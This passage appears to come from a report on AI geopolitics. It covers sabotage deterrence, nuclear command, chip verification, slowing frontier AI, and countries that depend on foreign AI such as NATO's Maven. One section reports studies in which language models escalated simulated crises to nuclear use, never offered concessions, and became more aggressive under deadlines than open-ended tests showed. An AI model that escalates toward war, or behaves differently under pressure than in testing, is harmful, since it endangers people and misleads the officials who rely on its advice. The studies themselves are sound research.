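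It is also hard to decide what counts as a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most concerned about AI that improves itself without human researchers, but companies are automating their research gradually, as Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest. A rival that waits for full autonomy may act too late, but if it acts when AI leads half of the work, it would be attacking a company for writing software more efficiently.

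Sabotage may also achieve too little. Developers save copies of a model throughout its training, so they may lose only hours of work in a crash. Destroying the data centre would set them back much further, but the United States has many other large ones and China has few, so the threat is weaker against the United States than against China. Supporters can reply that even a delay of a few months allows time for negotiation.

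The comparison with nuclear deterrence is also misleading. Under mutual assured destruction, states threaten to retaliate, so no state has to use force unless another strikes first. MAIM requires a state to be ready to strike a country that has not attacked anyone. That country may retaliate, or mistake an attack on a data centre's power supply for the start of a wider war.

Iran's nuclear programme is the closest real example of a state using sabotage to hold back a rival's technology. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2010. Israel and the United States bombed nuclear sites in June 2025 and went to war with Iran in February 2026, but the programme was still unresolved that August. The case shows that a state may move from covert sabotage to war without ending the programme it fears. It was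 not a test of mutual deterrence, because Iran could not threaten similar sabotage in return.

### Language models in simulated crises

If governments take advice from language models in such a crisis, the models' own tendencies could affect the outcome. In an early test in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each govern an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. All five models they tested tended to escalate, often unpredictably, and a few runs ended in nuclear attacks. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now very old, and one of the five had not been trained to follow instructions.

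Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, studied longer crises with newer models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two imaginary nuclear powers based loosely on the Cold War superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one to imitate an accident, and only the side responsible knew it was unintended.

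At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice when accidents escalated actions that were already extreme. Opponents responded to nuclear threats and attacks by reducing their level of force only 25 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

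| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline | Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% |

Win counts exclude games that a model played against itself. GPT-5.2 changed the most when the scenario set a deadline. Without a deadline, it was so restrained that its opponents came to ignore its threats, but with one it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game. A government that had tested it only in open-ended crises would have badly misjudged how it would behave under time pressure.

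The rules of the game explain some of this aggression. In each turn, the side that chose the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and enough territory won the game. Real leaders have rarely been able to count on such a reward for escalating. In every game about a rising and a declining power, models argued for acting before the balance shifted, which Payne counts as support for theories of preventive war. But some prompts had already suggested this argument by telling the models that the opportunity might not come again.

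Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for firm statistics and that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadlines may not explain the whole change in behaviour. No human players faced the same crises for comparison. Much stronger models have since replaced the three in the study, and they may behave differently. The experiment is better evidence that a model's restraint can depend on the framing of the problem than that AI advisers would start a nuclear war.

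In *Computer says, "war"*, Erskine and Miller (2026) expect AI to influence decisions to go to war in two ways. It may advise leaders, or it may start hostilities itself, for example when autonomous vehicles from two navies react to each other or when software responds automatically to a cyberattack. Like Kane and Chaudhry, they worry that people will defer to fluent models. Their claim that language models cannot deliberate is debatable now that AI has proved famous conjectures. But a model that reasons well could still have the wrong aims, and a leader would still be responsible for following its advice.

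### Warning time and nuclear command

A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia, and one from a nearby submarine may take less than 15. A leader who wants to launch before the missiles land has to decide within minutes. In September 1983, Soviet satellites indicated that five American missiles were in flight. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that a real attack would involve many more and reported a false alarm. The satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

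False alarms are likely to far outnumber real attacks. If a convincing false alarm comes once in ten years and a surprise attack once in a thousand years, only about one alarm in a hundred is real. A system that launched automatically would therefore be extremely dangerous, even if it missed no attacks. Training it to tell false alarms from real attacks would also be hard, because no country has records of a real nuclear missile attack.

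AI could give leaders more time to decide instead of deciding for them. Suppose officers need eight minutes to check a warning, and an order takes ten minutes to carry out. With 30 minutes until impact, the leader has 12 minutes to think. If software could check the sensors in one minute, the leader would have 19. The extra time helps only if the leader uses it and remains willing to question the software's result. Automation bias might discourage such questioning when the software reports high confidence.

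Several nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge of launch decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed this for the United States and China. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear state would keep to such a limit. They point to the Soviet "dead hand", a system that automated parts of the launch process in case an attack killed the leadership. They also suggest that weaker states might find automation attractive as they fall behind. Such promises also leave states free to use AI in the analysis leaders use to judge whether an attack is under way.

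An advantage to striking first can make these problems much worse. Powell treats this as another commitment problem, because a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to attack first. If war destroys a fifth of what is at stake, no peaceful split will satisfy both sides once striking first, rather than second, raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points. An AI-planned cyberattack on a command system or a way to find submarines might create an advantage that large. Rendall and colleagues report that Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat even superintelligent attempts to disarm a nuclear power. But they argue that an unfounded fear of a first strike could make leaders quick to attack in a crisis.

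The best protection is a force that can survive an attack, because its owner does not have to launch on a warning. A state that worries about AI could invest in submarines, mobile launchers and backup communications independent of its main networks. These measures also reassure its rival, which has less to fear from a government that can wait before responding.

### Verification, hardware and hotlines

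Governments could reduce the fear of a sudden shift by letting each other check what their AI developers are doing. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist, proposed a method for verifying limits on large training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and compare the fingerprints with the developer's declared training records. If a secret run occupied 1 per cent of a country's declared chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one chip used in that run.

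The weakness of inspection is that it can miss undeclared chips. By CNAS's median estimate, smugglers brought about 70 times as many restricted chips into China in 2024 as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model. Large data centres are easier to find because they need so much power and cooling, but a state could spread hidden chips across many small sites. Better algorithms also keep reducing the number of chips it needs. Inspection can therefore limit the size of a secret programme but cannot prove that none exists.

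Chips could also enforce some limits themselves. A trusted server can send a chip a coded request and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. Engineers could design other chips not to join a cluster above an agreed size.

It is difficult to get each government to trust the hardware. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chips, but Nvidia denied that the chips had them. A mechanism that lets the United States enforce an agreement might also let it switch off Chinese data centres in a dispute. China would probably want to inspect the mechanism's design or help build it, and the United States would have to accept similar devices in its own data centres.

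Crisis channels are relatively inexpensive and can stop an accident from turning into a war. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after slow messages had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. A similar AI channel could let a government explain that a drone had malfunctioned or that it had not ordered a cyberattack. But a channel is useful only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. A hotline also cannot solve a commitment problem, because it does not make a rising state's promises more credible.

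### Pacing the frontier

Slowing AI development is a direct way to slow the shift in power. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that asked the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who opposes a general pause, proposed specific rules that November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Government evaluators would work inside the laboratories, officials could block risky training, and a developer would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

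American companies would lose part of their lead if they alone waited. Chinese models trail by about four to eight months on most careful measures, so one wait of two to three months would erase between a quarter and three quarters of that lead if Chinese developers kept working at the same pace. The American advantage in compute would help the companies recover, though that would be less certain if Chinese developers also began to automate their research.

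A short delay by one company may also achieve little, because rivals and later work can make up for most of it. Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

Whether a slowdown in AI development reduces the risk of war depends on whether a rival can see it. An American company's announcement of a pause will not reassure a government that suspects a hidden breakthrough, since the company might continue the work in secret. Evaluators inside laboratories would reassure foreign governments only if those governments received some of the findings or had inspectors of their own. Companies would resist either arrangement because it could reveal how to build a better model.

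Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. If they are right, the two governments could begin with modest steps, such as declaring their largest training runs in advance. They would then learn whether they could verify each other's declarations, before either had to give up much of its lead.

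## Countries that depend on foreign AI

Nearly all countries other than the United States and China use AI that foreign companies design and often run abroad. If Washington and Beijing agreed to slow their most advanced AI projects, these countries would be affected without having had a say in the decision. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, calls this position managed dependency. He argues that only the United States and China can realistically hope for independent access to every layer of AI, so other governments must choose what they depend on and whose terms they accept.

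### What dependence consists of

Researchers at Oxford University found in 2025 that only 32 countries had data centres specialised for AI. Companies in other countries have to rent chips abroad, usually in dollars, and their governments have no chips of their own to mobilise in a crisis.

A country that owns a data centre can still import the models that run in it. The foreign developer has already decided which questions the model refuses and which languages it handles well. Data can also be under foreign authority even when it never leaves the country. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to American authorities without France's consent, though he said the company had never done so.

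Imported systems may also suit local conditions badly. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) points out that poorer countries often use systems trained on Western data, which miss local practices and infrastructure. These systems can also cost more to use in some languages, because developers charge by the token. A 2023 study by Aleksandar Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in some languages as in others. Newer models have narrowed this difference, but a ministry working in a poorly supported language may still pay more and get worse answers.

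### How wide the gap is

Three widely used measures show a large gap between rich and poor countries. Microsoft estimates how many people use generative AI. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores how well prepared economies are for AI, and the British consultancy Oxford Insights does the same for governments.

| Measure | Richer group | Poorer group |
|---|---|---|
| Working-age people using generative AI, late 2025 (Microsoft) | 24.7% in the Global North | 14.1% in the Global South |
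| Preparedness of the economy, from 0 to 1 (IMF, 2024) | 0.68 in advanced economies | 0.32 in low-income countries |
| Readiness of government, from 0 to 100 (Oxford Insights, 2024) | About 80 in North America | About 30 in sub-Saharan Africa |

Of the three, only Microsoft's figure measures AI use. The IMF's index covers conditions such as digital infrastructure, skills and regulation. Oxford Insights gives credit for measures such as a published AI strategy, which a government can write without changing how its offices work.

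Much of the gap in AI use comes from low internet use. Okolo and Raji cite 2024 figures showing that 27 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet, compared with 67 per cent worldwide. Dependence on foreign AI does not by itself keep use low, since Singapore and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) rely heavily on American technology and top Microsoft's ranking of AI use.

Forecasts suggest that AI could widen income gaps between countries. *The Next Great Divergence*, which the UN Development Programme published in December 2025, suggests that AI could add about two percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, but warns that it could also reverse the long trend of poorer countries catching up with richer ones. *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper from the same year, modelled the world economy and found that AI could boost growth in advanced economies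 by more than twice as much as in low-income countries. Better preparation and access would reduce the difference but probably not remove it.

Both groups of countries can gain from AI while the income gap between them takes longer to close. Suppose a country has a tenth of a richer country's income per person and grows by 5 per cent a year, while the richer one grows by 2 per cent. The poorer country will catch up in about 79 years. If AI adds one percentage point to the richer country's growth and 0.4 to the poorer one's, catching up will take about 100 years, although people in both countries will be better off throughout than they would have been without AI.

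### What dependence costs a government

A government that relies on foreign tools may understand its own country less well. In Nemkova's test of conflict forecasts, for example, an official in South Sudan who relied on Llama 3.3 would have received the same alarm every time. Foreign companies may also know more about the country than its government. A foreign payments company can see a fall in spending weeks before the finance ministry has any statistics.

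Countries can also lose access to foreign forecasts. The Famine Early Warning Systems Network, which the United States funds, stopped publishing in January 2025 when the Trump administration froze foreign aid. It resumed some of its work only months later. Governments and aid agencies that used its forecasts had not caused the freeze and could do little to end it.

A government is in a weaker negotiating position when it has no alternative to a foreign AI model. Suppose a foreign model is worth $50 million a year to a tax authority and costs its supplier $10 million to provide. If the authority has no substitute, the supplier can charge almost $50 million. If the authority could instead run an open-weight model worth $35 million after costs, it would pay no more than $15 million for the foreign one. The substitute saves the authority up to $35 million a year, even if the authority never uses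 it.

Suppliers' decisions can affect customers in countries that have no part in a dispute. In July 2025 Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union, but not India, imposed sanctions on it. Microsoft restored the services within days, after Nayara went to court. Close US allies have little more protection, as Britain and the EU's cybersecurity agency found when the US government restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

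Dependent countries also have little say over AI rules. The UN's trade and development body, UNCTAD, reported in 2025 that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, were party to none of seven major international initiatives on AI governance. Okolo and Raji describe how European rules spread to countries with different problems and less capacity to enforce them. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy addresses risks that matter more locally, such as electronic waste and data centres that threaten water supplies. But the strategy is not binding, and if a small country turns it into strict law, a foreign supplier may leave rather than comply.

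### What they gain

Dependent countries get tools they could not have built themselves. Using a frontier model costs Kenya far less than building one would have. In 2025 OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, published a study of nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with an assistant based on an OpenAI model made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI has an interest in such results, and the study did not establish that patients recovered better.

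Späth thinks countries can get most of what states want from AI, including logistics, targeting and tools for government, through access to foreign systems. But this access may benefit a government more than its citizens, as when autocracies import facial recognition to control unrest.

AI weather forecasting is a good test of how much a country can gain from AI it doesn't own, because several of the best models are open. Conventional forecasting uses a supercomputer to solve equations for how air, heat and water move. An AI model instead learns from decades of weather data how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. Once trained, Google DeepMind's GraphCast can produce a ten-day forecast in under a minute on a single chip. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its own AI model alongside its conventional one in February 2025 and has published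 the AI model's parameters.

That summer, India's agriculture ministry used such models, from ECMWF and Google, to send about 38 million farmers forecasts of when the monsoon would arrive. Researchers had first tested which models worked best for the Indian monsoon. The forecasts gave farmers up to four weeks' notice and predicted a long pause in the monsoon's advance, which could have ruined newly planted seed. India needed a way to reach farmers and people who could test the models, but it did not need to train a model itself.

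Some dependence remains even here, because every forecast starts from an estimate of the atmosphere's present state, which a few large centres produce using data from satellites, balloons and weather stations worldwide. If those centres stopped sharing their estimates, the models would still run but would lack a current starting point. Local observation is also poor in many countries. A widely cited count gives Africa 37 weather radars and Europe 345, so African forecasters are less able to spot an approaching sudden storm or check whether a model suits their region.

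Weather is also an unusually favourable case because storms cross borders, so every country needs its neighbours' observations. Governments have exchanged them since the nineteenth century. The American government has no comparable need for anything Malawi could offer in exchange for a frontier model.

### NATO's Maven

Allies can negotiate better access than other countries, but the arrangement may tie them more closely to the supplier. NATO finalised its purchase of a version of Maven, Palantir's targeting and intelligence platform, on 25 March 2025, according to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025). Rozouvan's *NATO agrees sole-source procurement of Palantir's Maven* reports that the process took six months and involved no competing bids. The platform reached full readiness on 22 June 2026, according to the NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *NATO Maven Smart System Achieves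 Full Technical Operational Capability* (2026). The platform is also cleared to run on NATO's classified network.

All 32 NATO members have access, according to Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle*. A small member with no reconnaissance satellites can therefore work from the same picture as a large one. SIGNAL Media's *NATO's 'Digital Lethality Branch' Breaks Records in Drive for Alliance-Wide Interoperability* puts the number of users at more than 10,000. But not all officers want to use it. Colonel Arnel David, the American who runs the programme, told Forces News that senior commanders support it, while many officers of his own rank would rather stick with PowerPoint.

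David told SIGNAL Media that NATO has "full sovereignty" over the system because it owns the data, keeps them on its own servers and controls software updates. Members can also restrict how others use their intelligence. If a country labels an image "not for targeting", the software can keep it out of the targeting process. NATO's version runs models from France's Mistral and America's Meta and can run others, so losing one company's model would not disable it.

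These safeguards reduce the risk of a sudden cut-off, since Palantir could not simply close NATO's account as a cloud company might. They protect NATO less well over several years, because Palantir writes the software. Without its engineers, the platform would slowly fall behind new threats and develop faults that nobody else knew how to repair. NATO may also have bought a weaker version. General Patrick Justel, a deputy chief of staff of the French army, has said that it differs from the American one and has "certainly not the same performance".

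Several NATO members are looking for a replacement for Palantir. Euronews (2026) reports that Germany's head of cyber defence, Thomas Daum, called it "inconceivable" to give industry staff access to the national database, and that Denmark wants local software despite a seven-year deal with Palantir. The Netherlands wants a European alternative within two years, according to *European defense firms challenge Palantir as militaries seek US alternatives* (Reuters, in The Jerusalem Post, November 2026). France tested its own platform, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise in June and plans to have a field-ready version by mid-2027.

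Germany's shortlisted systems would not match Palantir's, but a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that they should meet about 80 per cent of the need within a year. Whether that is enough depends on how likely Germany thinks it is to be cut off. If losing Maven in a war would leave its forces with nothing, a dependable system that is 80 per cent as good is the better choice once the chance of losing Maven exceeds 20 per cent. NATO's copy would probably keep working for some time, which raises that threshold. A country could also keep both, at greater cost, and France says Arcadia will work with NATO's systems.

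Leaving too quickly is also risky. Ynetnews' *France moves to cut Palantir ties in tech sovereignty push* cites experts who warn that weaker substitutes could damage European defence. The German Marshall Fund (2026) adds that governments that want to build up their own defence industries are less willing to develop systems jointly with the United States. Replacing Palantir would also leave other dependencies in place, such as reliance on SpaceX. Ukraine reported in November that disruptions to its SpaceX service had affected the entire front line.

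### National compute and regional pools

A government that wants more independence can start by building its own data centres and models, but the cost depends on what it wants to do with them. Suppose a government has 50,000 officials who each use 20,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Together they need about 35,000 tokens a second. If a server produces 3,000 tokens a second and costs $400,000, 12 servers would be enough, at a cost of about $5 million.

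Wartime use does not necessarily require much more computing capacity. Späth reports that the American military's AI use in the Iran campaign peaked at roughly 20 billion tokens a day. Spread evenly over 24 hours, that would take about 77 of the same servers, which would cost about $31 million, less than a modern fighter jet. These rough figures leave out power, buildings and staff, but they suggest that many countries could afford to run language models for their armed forces. Those countries would still lack America's satellites and intelligence records.

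Competing at the frontier costs far more. Saudi Arabia plans to spend $18 billion on large data centres by 2030. The UAE has announced a campus with a planned capacity of five gigawatts, the largest such project outside the United States. The campus will host American cloud companies and rely on chips that Washington can refuse to license, so the UAE will have compute on its territory but not full control over it. Clancy and Naugle point out that extra chips are also useless without enough electricity and water, and that data centres are physical targets, some of which Iran has attacked with drones.

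Countries can share these costs. Suppose ten Caribbean states each need 100 AI chips on their busiest day but only 30 on an average day. Separately, they would have to buy 1,000. If only one peaks at a time while the others need their average, a shared pool of 370 is enough. But a hurricane could hit several of them on the same day, so they would need rules for who goes first.

The EU is trying to pool resources on a larger scale, with €20 billion in committed investment for AI "gigafactories", though Späth notes repeated delays. Members may also distrust each other's companies. The Next Web's *Berlin fears France's Palantir rival is a new dependency, Politico reports* describes internal German notes which warn that Arcadia would replace dependence on an American company with dependence on French ones. Arcadia's data and technology come entirely from French defence suppliers. The European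 Commission declined to treat it as a common European project, and Germany is building its own platform. Dutch arms procurement minister Derk Boswijk told Reuters that Europe has plenty of expertise but that it is "very fragmented".

### Open-weight models and several suppliers

Open-weight models are the cheapest way for a government to avoid losing access to foreign AI. It can keep its copy whatever the developer does, and adapting a model costs a small fraction of training one from scratch. In late 2025, Singapore's national AI programme built a new version of its model for South-East Asian languages on Alibaba's Qwen, having earlier used Meta's Llama.

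Späth compares open-weight models to a rubber band because, after leading laboratories pull ahead, open models snap back to within a few months of them. But he stresses that this is only a recent pattern. If developers found a way to prevent distillation, or if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best work, countries that had planned around open models would be stuck with ageing ones. Alibaba has already kept some of its strongest models closed. A ministry that adopts a Chinese model also has to test it for censorship and hidden faults, which takes skilled people.

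Using several suppliers protects against the failure of any one of them, but it means paying to connect and test each system. It also helps less when the suppliers answer to the same government. Suppose a ministry uses two American models and has a 10 per cent chance of losing each in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing both is 1 per cent. If half of the risk to each comes from an American order that would cover both, the chance of losing both is just over 5 per cent. Replacing one of them with a French or open-weight model would protect the ministry better, even if that model were somewhat weaker.

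### Specialists and brokers

A country can also make other countries depend on it, as the Netherlands does with ASML's chip-making machines and Taiwan does with TSMC's factories. Both companies took decades to reach their position, so few countries can copy them. Japan is trying, and has put more than $16 billion of public money into Rapidus, which hopes to mass-produce advanced chips.

A state that hosts a critical chip supplier can still have limited freedom of action. ASML's machines contain American components, and Washington used that dependence to press the Dutch government into blocking exports to China, one of the company's biggest markets. Taiwan's allies want TSMC to build factories abroad, but each foreign factory slightly weakens their reason to defend the island. Taiwan therefore keeps its most advanced production at home.

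Data may be an easier speciality. Ukraine has opened more than two million hours of combat drone footage to over 100 allied defence companies for training AI. No peaceful country can produce such footage, so Ukraine has something to offer in return for weapons and software. However, once a company has trained a model on the footage, it no longer needs access to it, so Ukraine must keep supplying new material or negotiate a lasting share of the benefits.

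Some countries try to act as brokers between the great powers. Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, calls them technological swing states and discusses South Korea, Singapore and India. They can delay choosing a side, align with different powers on different issues, or help rival systems agree on common standards. Tran argues that because it is difficult to see inside AI models, Washington and Beijing may be unable to verify each other's claims. Both might then accept tests and audits by a capable third country, which would gain influence over the rules.

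Singapore has taken a small step in this direction. In 2025 it brought together researchers from the United States, China and elsewhere to agree on priorities for AI safety research. Neither the United States nor China has offered to let Singaporean inspectors into a leading laboratory, which is a much harder step than agreeing on research questions.

Countries that act as brokers between rival AI suppliers also risk having to choose one. The Emirati AI company G42 once used Chinese equipment alongside American technology. Under American pressure it agreed to remove the Chinese hardware, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it. The UAE got better access to American AI but lost some of its ability to play one supplier off against the other.

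### Offers to share AI

The two leading powers, the United States and China, both offer other countries access to AI, mainly on their own terms. In July 2025 President Trump ordered his administration to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips to applications. The same month, China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and promised to share Chinese experience and products with the Global South. A country that accepts either offer may get useful technology sooner, but replacing a complete package later would be expensive.

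Other proposals try to share the benefits of AI without tying countries to one power. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits that reached an extraordinary share of the world economy. Companies might agree because they think such profits are unlikely. But because the promise would take effect only at that level of profit, it would provide nothing while poorer countries are trying to build basic capacity.

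Participants at a special summit in Barbados in November 2026 proposed that governments, companies and philanthropies fund shared regional pools of AI chips to give every country a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The summit's call to action urges more investment in the Global South but does not oblige anyone to pay. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms.

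### The Paris Call and the UN proposal

The Paris Call, a declaration that France launched on 9 November 2026, contains more detailed commitments, but they concern safety rather than access. The text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), commits its signatories to use a common framework for evaluating frontier models, publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository. Developers promise to disclose known risks and to maintain ways of shutting down their models. Governments and companies agree to share information about serious incidents.

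Published test results and timely alerts would help a health ministry that can't afford its own testers. But the declaration, which opens by calling for AI that is "widely available to all", makes no commitment to provide compute or models. It also doesn't require a supplier or its government to give notice before cutting anyone off, so it would not have prevented the sudden loss of Fable in June.

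The Dutch government lists nine governments and nine companies as signatories to the declaration. Early reports, including *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), counted six countries and ten companies. Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026) notes that the declaration remained open to new signatories, which probably explains the additional governments. Sierra Leone is the only African country on the Dutch list. Neither count includes the United States, China, Google or Meta. According to Stanciuc, the declaration sets no shared limits on risk.

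At the Barbados summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres made a broader proposal, asking member states to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. They could begin with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he told the Security Council the next day that two new UN bodies could support this work: the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which gives every country a voice, and a scientific panel that provides them all with the same evidence.

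This would help include the 118 countries that UNCTAD found were outside the major initiatives. It would not give them more compute, and Guterres can't compel any state or company to take part. In September 2025 an American official told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. Even if the United States keeps to that position, other governments could agree on common tests and refuse to buy models that fail them. A large group of buyers would have more influence over American companies than any one country, but only if its members were willing to do without the best models while they negotiated.
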